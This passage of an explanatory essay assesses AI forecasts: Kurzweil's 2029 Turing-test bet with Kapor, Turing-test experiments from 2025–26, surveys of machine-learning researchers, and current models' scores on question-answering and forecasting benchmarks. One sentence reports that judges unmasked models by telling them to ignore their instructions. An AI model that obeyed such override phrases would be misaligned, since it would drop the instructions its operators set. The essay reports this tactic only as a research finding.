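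If the price halves every year and reaches $1 in 2029, the same computing power would have cost about $1 billion in 1999, $1 million in 2009 and $1,000 in 2019, and would cost $8 in 2026. It actually still costs at least thousands of dollars, so the price is far behind this schedule.

The brain estimate is also uncertain, since nobody can count the brain's calculations directly. If the brain needs 100 times as many, the price has to halve another 6.6 times before brain-scale computing costs a dollar. The delay depends on how fast prices fall:

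| Time for the price to halve | Delay | New date for one dollar |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 6.6 years | about 2036 |
| 18 months | 10 years | 2039 |
| 2 years | 13.3 years | 2042 |

The 2029 date doesn't depend heavily on Kurzweil's brain estimate, because the first machine to pass the test doesn't have to be cheap. If his price is right and his brain estimate is 100 times too low, the computing will cost $100 in 2029, which any laboratory can afford. By the same reasoning, a laboratory with a million dollars could have bought a computer matching his original estimate in 2009. Software development must account for the other twenty years, so the date depends mostly on the premise about brain research.

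That premise has the least arithmetic behind it. Kurzweil wrote that the resolution of brain scanning doubled every year, and that databases of brain scans and models doubled about as often. At that rate, the databases would become about 17 million times larger from 2005 to 2029. But a larger database does not necessarily bring a better understanding of its contents. Similarly, in Project Halo, the price of encoding a page fell steeply, but the program still had no method for answering many of the questions.

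The 2007 column also linked Kurzweil's date to Nova Spivack's map of the web. After the decade of Web 3.0, the map showed a "WebOS" stage, in which the internet would become a single planetary computer. The columnist wrote that, according to Kurzweil, this WebOS would be "parallel to the human brain" by 2029. However, the passage from Kurzweil that follows in the column discusses the price of simulating a brain and machines that combine human pattern recognition with accurate recall of trillions of facts, without mentioning the web.

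Spivack put the stage after Web 3.0 in the 2020s by counting in ten-year phases, and according to the column, he was unsure of the latest dates on his map. Readers could still easily have taken the two forecasts as support for each other, since both dates fell in the 2020s.

### Allen and Greaves: the brain gets harder to understand

Paul Allen and Mark Greaves, who had worked together on Project Halo, attacked the software premise in a 2011 essay for *Technology Review*, "The Singularity Isn't Near". The singularity is the point at which machines smarter than people start to change the world faster than anyone can predict. Allen and Greaves disputed Kurzweil's forecast that it would come in 2045.

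AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near* sets out Allen and Greaves's reasoning. Faster hardware isn't enough without the right software, and there are three ways to get that software: understand the brain scientifically, copy a brain without understanding it, or build something equivalent from scratch. A scientific understanding by 2045 would require progress to speed up enormously, but Allen and Greaves expected it to slow down because of what they called the "complexity brake". In a passage quoted in The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011), they wrote that understanding the brain's structure "is getting harder as we learn more", because closer study keeps revealing more variation between neurons.

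Both sides could be right about their own trend. Suppose brain data doubles every year, as Kurzweil said, but each further step in understanding takes ten times as much data as the last. Researchers would then take one step about every 3.3 years, which is steady progress but not exponential. A forecast that assumed exponential progress would give a date that was much too early. Neither side had a measure of understanding to show which was right.

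Kurzweil replied in the same magazine that the brain's complexity has a limit, because its design must fit in the genome. He put the relevant information at about 50 million bytes after compression, which is less than many computer programs. Most of the brain's detail must therefore come from repeating a smaller number of patterns. This is a good answer to the claim that every part of the brain needs its own explanation. But the genome describes how to grow a newborn's brain, and an adult who can answer questions has also had decades of learning. A short description can also be hard to understand, as with the rules of chess, which fit on a page but have consequences that people have studied for centuries.

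Researchers have since developed language models without settling the dispute. They trained the models on text without first finding out how the brain handles language, an approach closest to building something from scratch. The premise that programmers would learn the methods of intelligence from the brain has therefore proved largely wrong, even if the date turns out to be right. For Allen and Greaves to be right, none of the three ways could succeed before 2045, but their argument about the brain covered only one of them. Their essay was about superhuman machines, though, so a computer that passed the Turing test in 2029 would not refute it.

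### The bet with Mitchell Kapor

Kurzweil had by then bet on his forecast. In 2002, in *Bet 1*, he and Mitchell Kapor, the founder of the software company Lotus, staked $20,000 on whether a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. Kapor bet that none would. If he wins, the money goes to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group. If Kurzweil wins, it goes to the Kurzweil Foundation. The Long Now Foundation administers the bet.

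Turing had left many details of his test open, including its length. Kurzweil (2002), in *A wager on the Turing test*, gives the rules for the bet:

1. A committee with one member for each side and a third in the middle chooses three judges, along with three people to compete against the computer.
2. Each judge interviews the computer and the three people by text message, for two hours each. One trial therefore takes 24 hours of interviews.
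3. The computer and the people all try to seem human, and all of them may invent their life stories.
4. Each judge decides whether each of the four is human, and ranks them from least to most human.
5. The computer has to convince at least two of the three judges that it is human. Its median rank also has to equal or beat that of at least two of the three people.

A full session has at least three trials, or 72 hours of interviews. The rules don't specify how many trials the computer has to pass, so the committee would have to decide.

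The requirements are less strict than they sound for a computer that is indistinguishable from a person. If each judge picks one of the four at random as the machine, the computer has a 75% chance of convincing any one judge and about an 84% chance of convincing at least two of the three. It is less likely to pass the ranking requirement by luck, but its chance is still at least even because ties count in its favour.

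Two hours leave plenty of time for open questions. A judge could ask whether interest rates will rise and why, present a fact an hour later that suggests the opposite, and see whether the answer changes sensibly. The judge would assess the candidate's reasons and whether they fit what it said before.

But the judge is looking for an ordinary person's answer, and most people would answer rather vaguely. A computer that gave expert-level answers about interest rates, kidney disease and Danish politics would reveal that it was not human. The bet is therefore a demanding test of conversation, but passing it would not show that a computer can answer like a specialist. Still, Kurzweil's forecast is the first so far to specify a capability, a date, a test and judges, the four elements of a checkable forecast.

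### Kapor's case, and Kurzweil's reply

In *Why I Think I Will Win* (2002), Kapor wrote that he could imagine a machine winning *Jeopardy!* because the game depends on storing and recalling facts, and Watson won it nine years later. But Kapor argued that a conversation can be about anything in human experience, and that people know much of that through their bodies, senses and feelings, which a computer lacks. He thought a clever judge would therefore expose the computer by asking about the experiences that matter most to people.

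Kurzweil expected machines to learn a great deal from scanned books, but Kapor believed that most human knowledge is tacit, meaning that people have it but can't put it into words. Lenat had also thought that books lacked common sense, and had concluded that people should type it in, but on Kapor's view people can't type in much of it either.

Kapor also doubted that thinking is only information processing. Hormones regulate emotion, for example, and emotion affects thought, but scientists knew little about how the brain and the hormone system work together. He expected people to abandon the comparison of the brain to a computer, as they had abandoned the earlier comparison to a telephone switchboard.

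According to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014), Kurzweil answered that reverse-engineering the brain would allow programs to think as people do, and that this research was accelerating. If a program reproduced how the brain handles emotion, it might well talk about emotion convincingly. But Kapor doubted that premise, and Kurzweil had no such program to show.

A simpler reply to Kapor is that the rules let the computer lie about its life, so it doesn't need to have felt the wind on its face. It only has to write about the wind as a person would, and people have written about it a great deal. Kapor's argument works only if the judge asks about something people know from experience but have rarely described, or if the computer can't adapt the descriptions it has read.

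### The experiments of 2025 and 2026

Researchers have now run several tests with language models in which a judge compares the computer with one person. *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026) reports the largest. Judges chatted with the computer and the person at the same time on a split screen, then chose which was human.

| Test | Language model | Length | Judges | Judges identified the human |
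|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jones and Bergen | GPT-4.5 | 5 minutes | Students and paid online participants | 27% |
| Jones and Bergen | Llama 3.1 | 5 minutes | Students and paid online participants | 44% |
| Jones and Bergen, repeat | GPT-5 | 15 minutes | Paid online participants | 41% |
| Jones and Bergen, repeat | Llama 3.1 | 15 minutes | Paid online participants | 44% |
| Temtsin and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | No limit, about 14 minutes on average | People at a New Zealand university | 97% |
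| Segersven and Henttonen | ChatGPT 5.2 | 30 to 100 minutes | Volunteers from a Finnish university's database | 47% |

Random guessing would give 50%. In the five-minute games, judges picked GPT-4.5 as the human far more often than they picked the actual human. Jones and Bergen had told the models in the table to play an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. Without these instructions, judges correctly identified the human in 64% of games against GPT-4.5 and 62% against Llama.

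Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues (2025), in *A Rigorous Turing Test*, got the opposite result. Only one of their 37 judges mistook GPT-4-Turbo for the human. They also ran Turing's original parlour game, in which a man pretends to be a woman, and judges were right in only 43% of those games. Temtsin and colleagues suggest that short time limits may explain the earlier passes. But GPT-4-Turbo is a much older model than GPT-5, and they had told it to write formally, in no more than two sentences. In their data, judges were also not significantly more accurate in longer games.

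The longest and most recent test, which Segersven and Henttonen (2026) describe in *Cultural Competence in Context*, was in Finnish. They expected the model to fail because it had presumably been trained on much less Finnish than English. Of 36 final verdicts, 17 were right, 16 were wrong, and three were not counted because the judges were too unsure. With so few games, the judges' true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about a third to two thirds.

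The length is also misleading, because each judge was answering another player's questions at the same time, and half of the judges asked five questions or fewer. The researchers also told the model to match the length of the human's answers, which removed a useful clue. In Jones and Bergen's 15-minute games, a typical conversation had 22 messages. At that pace, a two-hour interview would have about 176 messages, and probably more, because the judge in the bet would not be splitting their time between two chats.

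None of these tests meets the rules of the bet. Besides the length, the bet requires three human competitors, a ranking, and judges the committee has chosen. The choice of judges could matter as much as the length. Jones and Bergen found that judges did best when they typed nonsense or told the model to ignore its instructions, but few tried this. The judges in Finland relied heavily on colloquial language as a sign of a human, which made them wrong more often than right. A committee that wanted a hard test would presumably choose judges who know which methods work.

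The experiments also provide some evidence about Kapor's argument. Asking about human experiences was one of the least effective tactics in Jones and Bergen's games, probably because the training text is full of them. In Finland, questions about memories, feelings and tastes helped judges slightly. Segersven and Henttonen, however, cite an earlier test among rock climbers, in which a language model got the slang and the facts right but was unconvincing about fear and the discipline of training. Kapor may therefore still be right about judges who share an experience that few people write about.

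To seem human, the models also had to hide what they knew. Judges were among the most accurate when they picked a player as the human because it didn't know something any AI should know. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Benjamin Bergen said the test is increasingly "measuring humanlikeness", since AI can already answer many questions faster and more accurately than people.

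The bet is still open. On the forecasting website Metaculus, 524 forecasters answering *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (2020) put the chance that a computer will pass the bet's test before 2030 at 85%. In 2014 the organisers of a contest announced that Eugene Goostman, a chatbot posing as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, had passed the Turing test. Kurzweil disputed this rather than claiming a win, and published his own conversation with the chatbot. The rules allow him to call for an official session before 2029 if he provides or raises the money, but none appears to have taken place.

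## Researchers' surveys and the record of past forecasts

Kurzweil worked out his date alone, but Katja Grace, who leads AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, has asked hundreds and later thousands of machine-learning researchers for theirs. She and her colleagues ran their survey in 2016, 2022, 2023 and December 2024, and published the latest results in September 2026. Three of the survey's tasks involve answering questions. In 2016, respondents gave two of these a 50% chance of being possible by 2026, so the forecast date for both has just arrived.

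### Three tasks about answering questions

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports the first survey. The survey went to 1,634 researchers who had published at two leading conferences, and 352 replied. Each respondent estimated when machines would be able to do a few tasks drawn at random from a list of 32.

| Task | One of the examples | Respondents | Even odds by |
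|---|---|---|---|
| Answer any "easily Googleable" factoid question "better than an expert on the relevant topic (with internet access)" | What is the poisonous substance in oleander plants? | 46 | 7.2 years (2023) |
| The same for any "factual but open ended question" | When does home insurance cover roof replacement? | 38 | 9.8 years (2026) |
| "Give good answers" to factual questions with "no definite correct answers" | How safe is seeing a chiropractor? | 47 | 10 years (2026) |

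Most of the survey's "open ended" questions are not open in the sense used here. For example, anyone can look up when insurance pays for a roof, though the answer takes a paragraph instead of a phrase. Its questions without definite answers come closer to that sense. One of these is what causes the demographic transition, the fall in death rates and then birth rates as countries develop. Specialists still argue about that, and a good answer has to weigh child mortality, schooling, city life and contraception against each other.

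The respondents gave both kinds of question about ten years, which is a little surprising because most of the people in the earlier sections thought weighing evidence was much harder than collecting it. The 2016 respondents apparently didn't, and they may have been right, since a single language model now does both. They expected unsolved questions to take far longer. They predicted that machines would need 43.4 years, until about 2059, to prove new theorems good enough for the top mathematics journals.

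In 2017, Grace and colleagues published a range of dates for some of the 32 tasks, but only the medians for these three. The later surveys repeated the tasks with minor changes of wording. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2023 survey, which had 2,778 respondents and about 250 estimates for each task. It lists six tasks that respondents expected to take more than ten years. None of them is about question answering, so the 2023 medians for all three fall no later than about 2033. The list does include proving publishable theorems, at 22 years, or about 2045, which is fourteen years earlier than in the 2016 survey.

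### How a median is built

These medians are not the answer of the middle respondent. Each respondent gives three points, for example a 10% chance within 4 years, 50% within 10 and 90% within 25. The researchers fit a smooth curve to the three points, average everyone's curves, and read off the year in which the average reaches 50%. Suppose three people estimate the chance that a program will answer open questions well:

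| | Within 5 years | Within 10 years | Within 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher A | 70% | 95% | 99% |
| Researcher B | 20% | 40% | 75% |
| Researcher C | 6% | 15% | 30% |
| Average | 32% | 50% | 68% |

The group's median is ten years, but none of the three would give that date. A's probability reaches 50% before the fifth year, B's after about 13 years and C's some time after the twentieth. The average probability also rises slowly, although A is nearly certain of success within ten years. A wide range in a published forecast can therefore mean either that everyone is unsure or that confident people disagree.

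The result also depends on how the question is framed. Half the respondents get fixed probabilities and estimate in how many years the chance of the event will reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The others get fixed periods, such as 10, 20 and 50 years, and estimate how likely the event is within each. The second group's answers imply later dates, although someone with a settled opinion would give the same probabilities over time in either format.

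The surveys also ask about "high-level machine intelligence", the point at which machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. In 2023, Grace and colleagues gave half the sample fixed probabilities and asked for the years, which produced a median of 17 years, or roughly 2040. They gave the other half fixed years and asked for the probabilities, which produced a median of 34 years, or roughly 2057. Nobody knows which way of asking gives more accurate forecasts, so they weighted the two equally and arrived at 2047.

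The wording of the question affects the forecasts even more. In every round, some respondents answered a question about "all occupations" instead of "every task", although a machine that can do every task should be able to do every job.

| Survey | Respondents | Even odds for every task | Years ahead | Even odds for all occupations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 45 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 38 | 2164 |
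| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 24 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 18 | 2098 |

The last row comes from Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press report on the September publication. Grace's team e-mailed 19,874 addresses and got replies from about 10%. They think the sample probably has too few researchers from the leading AI companies, which now publish less at the conferences that supplied the names. The results were 21 months old when they appeared.

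"Every task" includes answering open questions, so a consistent respondent would expect expert-level answers no later than the dates in the third column. But the gap of 56 to 104 years between two descriptions of much the same event suggests that few respondents had a settled view of the distant future. In 2016, respondents with first degrees from Asia expected machines to do every task within 30 years, and those with first degrees from North America expected it within 74. Seniority and citation counts made no clear difference. It's hard to see why the location of respondents' first university would matter so much if they had based their forecasts on the same technical evidence.

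*Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports on a 2019 survey of 296 researchers. Among those who had also taken part in 2016, the median forecast moved from 2062 to 2076. Yet the 2019 respondents expected AI to manage many individual tasks sooner than respondents had expected in 2016.

AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* advises against reducing a survey of AI timelines to one year. It suggests reporting that experts think full automation is unlikely (20%) to be feasible by 2048 but probably (80%) will be by 2103. This is much harder to quote than a single year such as 2047, but closer to what the respondents said.

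### Whether machines have done the three tasks

The survey specified a capability and a date, but didn't specify a test or who would judge the result. In 2023 Grace and colleagues kept every task from 2016 on the list, whether or not they thought machines could already do it. They said the 2016 survey had done a "fairly good job of forecasting" AI milestones, according to a January 2024 news article in Jimmys Post, *There's a 5% chance of AI causing humans to go extinct*. In the same article, Émile Torres of Case Western Reserve University objects that many AI experts "don't have a good track record". Grace and colleagues were assessing their own survey, and in January 2024 most of the ten-year forecasts still had two years to run.

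The factoid task is harder to check than it sounds. Taken literally, "any" means that one wrong answer is a failure, but experts make mistakes too, so it is more sensible to compare averages over many questions. A botanist with a browser will always get the oleander question right, so a program can match her or be faster but can't be more accurate. Another of the survey's examples is how many species of lizard live in Great Britain. There are three native species if the legless slow-worm is counted, and more if introduced species are included. An expert would probably explain this, and a judge with "3" in the answer key might mark her down for it.

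The expert in the comparison has also changed. An expert "with internet access" had a search engine in 2016, but by 2026 she can also ask a language model the question, check its answer and correct it. A program can hardly beat an expert who is free to use the same program, unless she makes its answers worse.

The task about questions without definite answers has no such comparison. It requires only "good answers" and doesn't specify who judges them. Language models have done this in the ordinary sense of "good". When asked about chiropractors, they typically answer that soreness is common, that strokes after neck manipulation are rare, and that researchers disagree about whether the manipulation causes them. If "good" means expert-level, a blind comparison is needed to settle the matter. The next section covers such tests.

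The survey's tasks require better-than-expert performance on questions that anyone can look up, but only good answers on questions that need judgement. None of the three tasks requires expert-level answers to open questions, which most of the earlier forecasters had promised.

The word "feasible" is more open to dispute. In the 2023 survey, a task was feasible if one of the best-funded laboratories could build a system to do it in less than a year, even if it chose not to. A system that appears in mid-2027 would show that the task had been feasible since about mid-2026. If no system exists, a respondent can still claim that some laboratory could have built one, and nobody can disprove the claim.

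Only a set of outcomes can show whether a forecaster's odds were right. The 2016 respondents gave machines at least even odds of doing 20 of the 32 tasks within ten years, and a panel of judges could now count how many of those tasks machines can do. That count would be weaker evidence than the results of 20 independent forecasts, because the same technology improved translation, school essays, simple programming and question answering. Anyone who foresaw language models would have been right about most of the tasks at once.

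### Collections of older forecasts

The best-known study of earlier predictions is *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012), by Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala. They used 257 statements about the future of AI, collected by what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit. Ninety-five of the statements gave a date for human-level AI, and more than a third of those dates were 15 to 25 years after the prediction. Forecasters may favour this range because it is near enough to interest people and far enough away that few will remember to check. Armstrong and Sotala also tested the popular idea that people predict human-level AI will arrive just in time to save their own lives, and found no sign of it.

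Armstrong and Sotala also reported, mistakenly, that experts' dates looked no different from other people's, and this became the study's most repeated finding. In 2016 Katja Grace noticed that the published spreadsheet had no column for whether a person was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala had used a column that recorded how each person arrived at the prediction, with "expert authority" as one of the options, so an AI researcher who gave a detailed argument counted as a non-expert. They agreed with the correction. The clustering still holds, but the study no longer provides evidence on whether expertise helps.

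In *What should we learn from past AI forecasts?* (2016), Luke Muehlhauser, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, concluded that excitement about human-level AI had peaked between 1956 and 1973, and that later writers often exaggerate the famous predictions of those years. After about 1973, few experts discussed human-level AI as a medium-term prospect. The second wave of excitement, in the early 1980s, was mainly about expert systems that companies could sell.

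He also found that about 70% of the forecasts came from three groups: the first AI scientists, a close circle of futurists who emerged in the 1990s, and people whom one blogger interviewed in 2011 and 2012. This is a serious weakness in the collection, because futurists who read each other's books don't make independent forecasts, and researchers who don't expect human-level AI for a century have little reason to publish a date. The common joke that human-level AI has always been twenty years away is therefore based on the forecasts of a fairly small number of people who chose to publish them.

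Surveys reduce this problem because they also reach researchers who would never have volunteered a prediction. In 2012 and 2013, Müller and Bostrom asked four groups of experts when a machine would be able to do most human professions as well as a typical person (*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, 2016). The responses put the date for even odds between 2040 and 2050. This is earlier than the 2061 date from the survey conducted in 2016, as expected, because that survey set a higher bar.

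Some of the forecasts in the earlier sections fit the pattern of 15 to 25 years. Lenat and Feigenbaum expected two decades of typing and reading, and Kurzweil's 2005 book gave a forecast of 24 years. Both concern machines with general human abilities. Forecasts about a particular system or technology had much shorter deadlines. The question-answering roadmap allowed five years, Cardoso allowed five to ten for the semantic web, and IBM allowed at most two for a medical product. Such deadlines are easier to check, and those in the earlier sections were usually missed.

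### Forecasts that were too slow

In surveys of researchers, the expected time until human-level AI fell from 45 years in 2016 to 18 in 2024, which doesn't fit the claim that it is always twenty years away. Most of the change happened between 2022 and 2023, after the release of ChatGPT. The expected date for AI to be able to do every task moved by thirteen years between those two surveys, but the dates for individual tasks moved by an average of only one year. Of the 32 tasks that appeared in both, 21 moved earlier and 11 later.

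Someone who uses all the available evidence should not be able to predict which way they will next change their mind. Successive median forecasts got steadily earlier, from 2061 to 2060, 2047 and then 2042, which suggests that the first ones were too late. This isn't proof, because a group can also overreact, and nobody can check a forecast for 2042 yet.

Short-term forecasts give firmer evidence than long-term ones. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, asked experienced forecasters to predict scores on several benchmarks (standard tests for AI systems) a year ahead. One was MATH, a set of high-school competition problems, on which the best program at the time scored 6.9%. The forecasters expected 12.7% by June 2022. By then, a Google language model trained on technical papers had scored 50.3%. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects including law and medicine,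 they expected 57.1% and the best score was 67.5%.

The Forecasting Research Institute ran a larger tournament in 2022 for specialists and "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in earlier contests. In 2025 the institute compared their forecasts with what had happened. The table gives the average probability that each group had assigned to results at least as good as the actual ones.

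| Result by mid-2025 | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Best score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Best score on QuALITY, questions about long passages | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Better language models raised all four results, so the results weren't independent, and each group may have made one large mistake about the pace of progress instead of four. If they had been independent, the superforecasters' figures would imply a chance of about 3 in 100,000 that all four would happen, and the specialists' about 1 in 500. Either way, the superforecasters' good record in forecasting elections and wars did not prevent the error. The specialists did better, which is some evidence that expertise is useful, and Armstrong and Sotala's data could not provide such evidence.

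Forecasters were too cautious about MMLU and QuALITY, which both test question answering. Lenat, the roadmap's committee and Spivack had been too hopeful about the same ability. But the questions in these tests have an answer key, so developers can immediately measure the effect of each change to a program. Rising scores are therefore weak evidence about how well programs can answer open questions.

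The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a standing panel of scientists, economists, industry leaders and strong forecasters every month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes it as an attempt to record what these groups believe about AI and why. Frequent surveys can show when people changed their minds and whether a particular result caused it. However, some questions cover long periods. The April and May 2026 round asked about AI's effects on the United States over the next 20 years, according to the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

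## How the systems of 2025 and 2026 do on the forecasters' own tests

People now put open questions to language models connected to a search engine. The same program can take a science exam, estimate the chance of an interest rate rise and plan a holiday, though nobody built it specifically for any of these tasks. Most of the tests that the earlier forecasters set or implied have a modern version, so their forecasts can be compared with results.

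### From training text to a written answer

After a language model has learned to predict text, its developer trains it in two more ways. People compare pairs of answers, and the developer adjusts the model to write more like the ones they prefer. For problems with a checkable result, such as a calculation or a piece of software, a computer marks the model's attempts, and the developer adjusts the model towards whatever led to the right ones. The finished model can search the web, open pages and run calculations while it works through a problem at length before replying.

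Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes one of these systems at work. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, let the blog's author try its program, and he asked how likely it was that the rate of colds would halve by 2040. Some Silicon Valley philanthropists had just started a project to end respiratory infections. Within two minutes the program had started three subagents (helper programs that each take part of the question) and read 16 websites. After five minutes it put the chance at 7% and gave four reasons:

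1. More than 200 viruses cause colds, and fifty years of work on vaccines have failed.
2. The project's own schedule leaves little time for trials and approval.
3. Few people would regularly use a nasal spray against a mild illness.
4. The United States does not routinely count colds across its population, so a fall would be hard to demonstrate.

This has the form of an expert's answer. The program treats the reasons as hurdles that the project must clear in turn, and the chance of clearing four independent hurdles with even odds is about 6%, so 7% at least fits the argument. But the fourth hurdle concerns proving that colds have become rarer, which is different from making them rarer. A reader who doesn't know the field also can't tell whether 7% is a better answer than 2% or 20%, and the outcome won't be known until 2040.

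The older plans predicted much of this. The American roadmap called for programs that could split a hard question into simpler ones, combine several documents and justify the result in writing, and WatsonPaths did some of that for medical cases. Etzioni was right that people would never type in enough knowledge by hand. Hardly anyone expected that a program could do without a knowledge base. A very large amount of text evidently contains enough common sense, directly or indirectly, for a program to get by, although Lenat thought that writers left it out.

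Language models can't show how they reached an answer as reliably as Cyc, which could display the rules that led to a conclusion. A model's explanation may be sensible without describing the calculation that produced its answer.

### Science exams

Project Halo's AP exam is no longer much of a challenge, so researchers have written harder ones. The best known is Humanity's Last Exam, which the Center for AI Safety, a Californian non-profit, and the company Scale AI released in January 2025. It has 2,500 questions, most of them at the level of a doctoral student or above, in subjects from classics to chemistry. The organisers kept a question only if the leading models of the time failed it, so the best scores were below 10% at the start. In November 2025 Google reported that its Gemini 3 Pro model scored 37.5% without a search engine.

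A filter like this also raises the share of questions with wrong answers in the key. Suppose specialists submit 1,000 questions, 50 of which have a wrong answer in the key, and the models can answer 90% of the sound ones. The filter keeps the 95 sound questions that the models get wrong. It also keeps all 50 faulty ones, because a model that answers those correctly is marked wrong. About a third of the final exam would then be faulty, although only 5% of the submissions were. Something like this seems to have happened. FutureHouse, a research non-profit, reported in July 2025 that about 29% of the exam's text-only chemistry and biology questions had answers that conflicted with published research.

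The exam is also narrower than its name suggests, because each question has a single short answer that a computer can mark. Explanations earn no marks, whereas Halo's graders gave half the marks for them.

### Predicting events

The roadmap included a question about the chance of a Federal Reserve rate rise but gave no way to grade the answer. ForecastBench, a test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, deals with this by using many questions. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, some come from prediction markets, where people bet on events. A program generates others from databases, including FRED, a large public store of economic statistics such as interest rates.

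The usual measure is the Brier score, the square of the gap between the forecast and the outcome. If a program gives a rate rise a 70% chance and the rise happens, it scores (1 − 0.7)², or 0.09. If the rise doesn't happen, it scores 0.7², or 0.49. Lower is better, and somebody who always says 50% scores 0.25. A forecaster whose 70% forecasts come true seven times in ten averages 0.21 on them, so well-judged confidence improves the score, while overconfidence worsens it.

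In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several models were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters.

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters answered their questions in 2024 and have not taken part since. The institute has to estimate how they would have done on the newer questions, and it admits that the estimate gets less reliable each month. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a commercial reason to object, but the objection is sound. "Indistinguishable" is also weaker than "equal", because a test with few questions can't detect real differences between forecasters.

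Dominus (2026) raises a different problem, which is that ForecastBench gives each forecaster the current market price on market questions, so a program can score well by copying it. By 11 August 2026 the benchmark had covered 527 forecasters, counting each version of each program separately. Among those with enough finished questions, 442 did worse than the price they had been given, and none reliably beat it. Some could seem to beat it by luck, since if 500 forecasters were only as good as the price, a statistical test with a 5% false-alarm rate would declare about 25 of them better. An AI system called Cassi and the superforecasters' median came closest to reliably beating the price, so the finding counts against the humans' score on these questions as much as the machines'.

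*FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents* (Ding, Guo and Xu, 2026) reports a similar result in football. Four leading models searched for evidence before each of the tournament's 104 matches and gave probabilities for a win, a draw and a loss. They chose the same favourite in 92% of matches, and none had a better Brier score than the betting market. This shows a limit on what the models added to public information, but it doesn't show that they forecast badly, because World Cup betting markets are hard for anyone to beat.

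The Metaculus Cup is a live contest in which people and programs answer the same questions over a season. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that on 5 September 2026 an AI won it for the first time, against hundreds of entrants. Other AIs came second and fifth. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen, compares such results to exhibition matches rather than strict head-to-head competitions. A year earlier, the same forecaster had written that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters, but now thinks they are close.

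His explanation is mostly about effort, since a model can do research in half an hour that would take him a week. Preseen's program read election results in Amharic for a question about Ethiopia, and followed Vatican newsletters for one about the Pope's travels. He still thinks its judgement is generally worse than a person's, but now believes judgement matters less than he once thought, since people often rely on it when they lack time for analysis. Programs also can't open some web pages, are sometimes too confident, and miss connections that other forecasters would make.

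Some developers point to profits instead. One of Preseen's developers turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on Kalshi, a prediction market. That is nearly sixteen doublings, which requires repeatedly staking a large part of the money, so luck and the size of the bets must account for some of the gain. The return is the sixth best in Kalshi's history, so it was also selected from the results of a very large number of bettors.

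In February 2026, Metaculus (2026) projected that AI would pass its community of forecasters by April 2026 and its paid professionals by mid-2027. Unlike most of the forecasts in the earlier sections, this projection specifies the test, the date and the people to beat. The September cup is good evidence that programs can now compete with strong amateurs, but the projected date for passing the professionals is still most of a year away.

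None of this covers the second half of the borrower's question, why the rate would rise. A forecast gets the same Brier score whether the reasons behind it are right or wrong. A forecaster who understood the causes could also say how the chance of a rise would change if unemployment jumped. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tried such conditional questions about a year earlier, the models did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. The specialists its author spoke to thought the models had improved but were still behind the top superforecasters, though they did not yet have a good measurement.

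### Planning a trip under constraints

Markoff's family wanted a warm vacation with an eleven-year-old for $3,000. TravelPlanner, a 2024 test, contains 1,225 similar requests, each with a budget and often other conditions, such as a type of cuisine or a room where children are allowed. The program has to look up flights, hotels, restaurants and sights in a database and write a plan for each day. A plan for several days can go wrong in dozens of places, and a single error makes it fail. GPT-4, then one of the best models, met all the conditions in 0.6% of its plans.

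Researchers at MIT then had the language model translate the request into formal conditions and gave those to a solver, a program that searches systematically for a combination that satisfies all of them. With this arrangement, 93.9% of plans passed. The solver does much the same job as the semantic web's query over published data, and similar software had existed for decades. The language model added what the semantic web lacked, a program that could turn the family's sentence into that query.

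Both figures come from old models, and current ones probably plan better unaided. However, TravelPlanner tests only whether a plan meets the conditions, not whether the eleven-year-old would enjoy the week.

### Who grades a report

The most direct test of expert-level answers is a blind comparison. OpenAI's GDPval, from September 2025, uses tasks from 44 occupations, such as writing a legal brief or a nursing care plan. A professional from the same field picks the better of two pieces of work, one by a person and one by a program, without being told which is which. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 did best in the first round, where its work was rated at least as good as the person's in just under half of the comparisons. By December 2025, OpenAI reported 71% for its own GPT-5.2.

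On that measure, programs had met the forecasters' standard for a good deal of professional writing. OpenAI runs the test and sells one of the products tested, though it published the first round, which a rival won. A more basic limit is that each task comes with clear instructions and the necessary files. In real work, much of a specialist's skill goes into finding out what the client needs.

Specialists' preferences can also mislead. In the first GDPval round, Claude did particularly well on layout and appearance, while GPT-5 was stronger on accuracy, so specialists may partly be choosing the better-looking document. Specialists also disagree with each other. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites two experiments at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in which two committees reviewed the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a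 quarter of the decisions, and a second committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. Both figures hold if, for example, each committee accepts 25 papers out of 100 and they agree on only 12 or 13 of them, which leaves about 25 on which they disagree.

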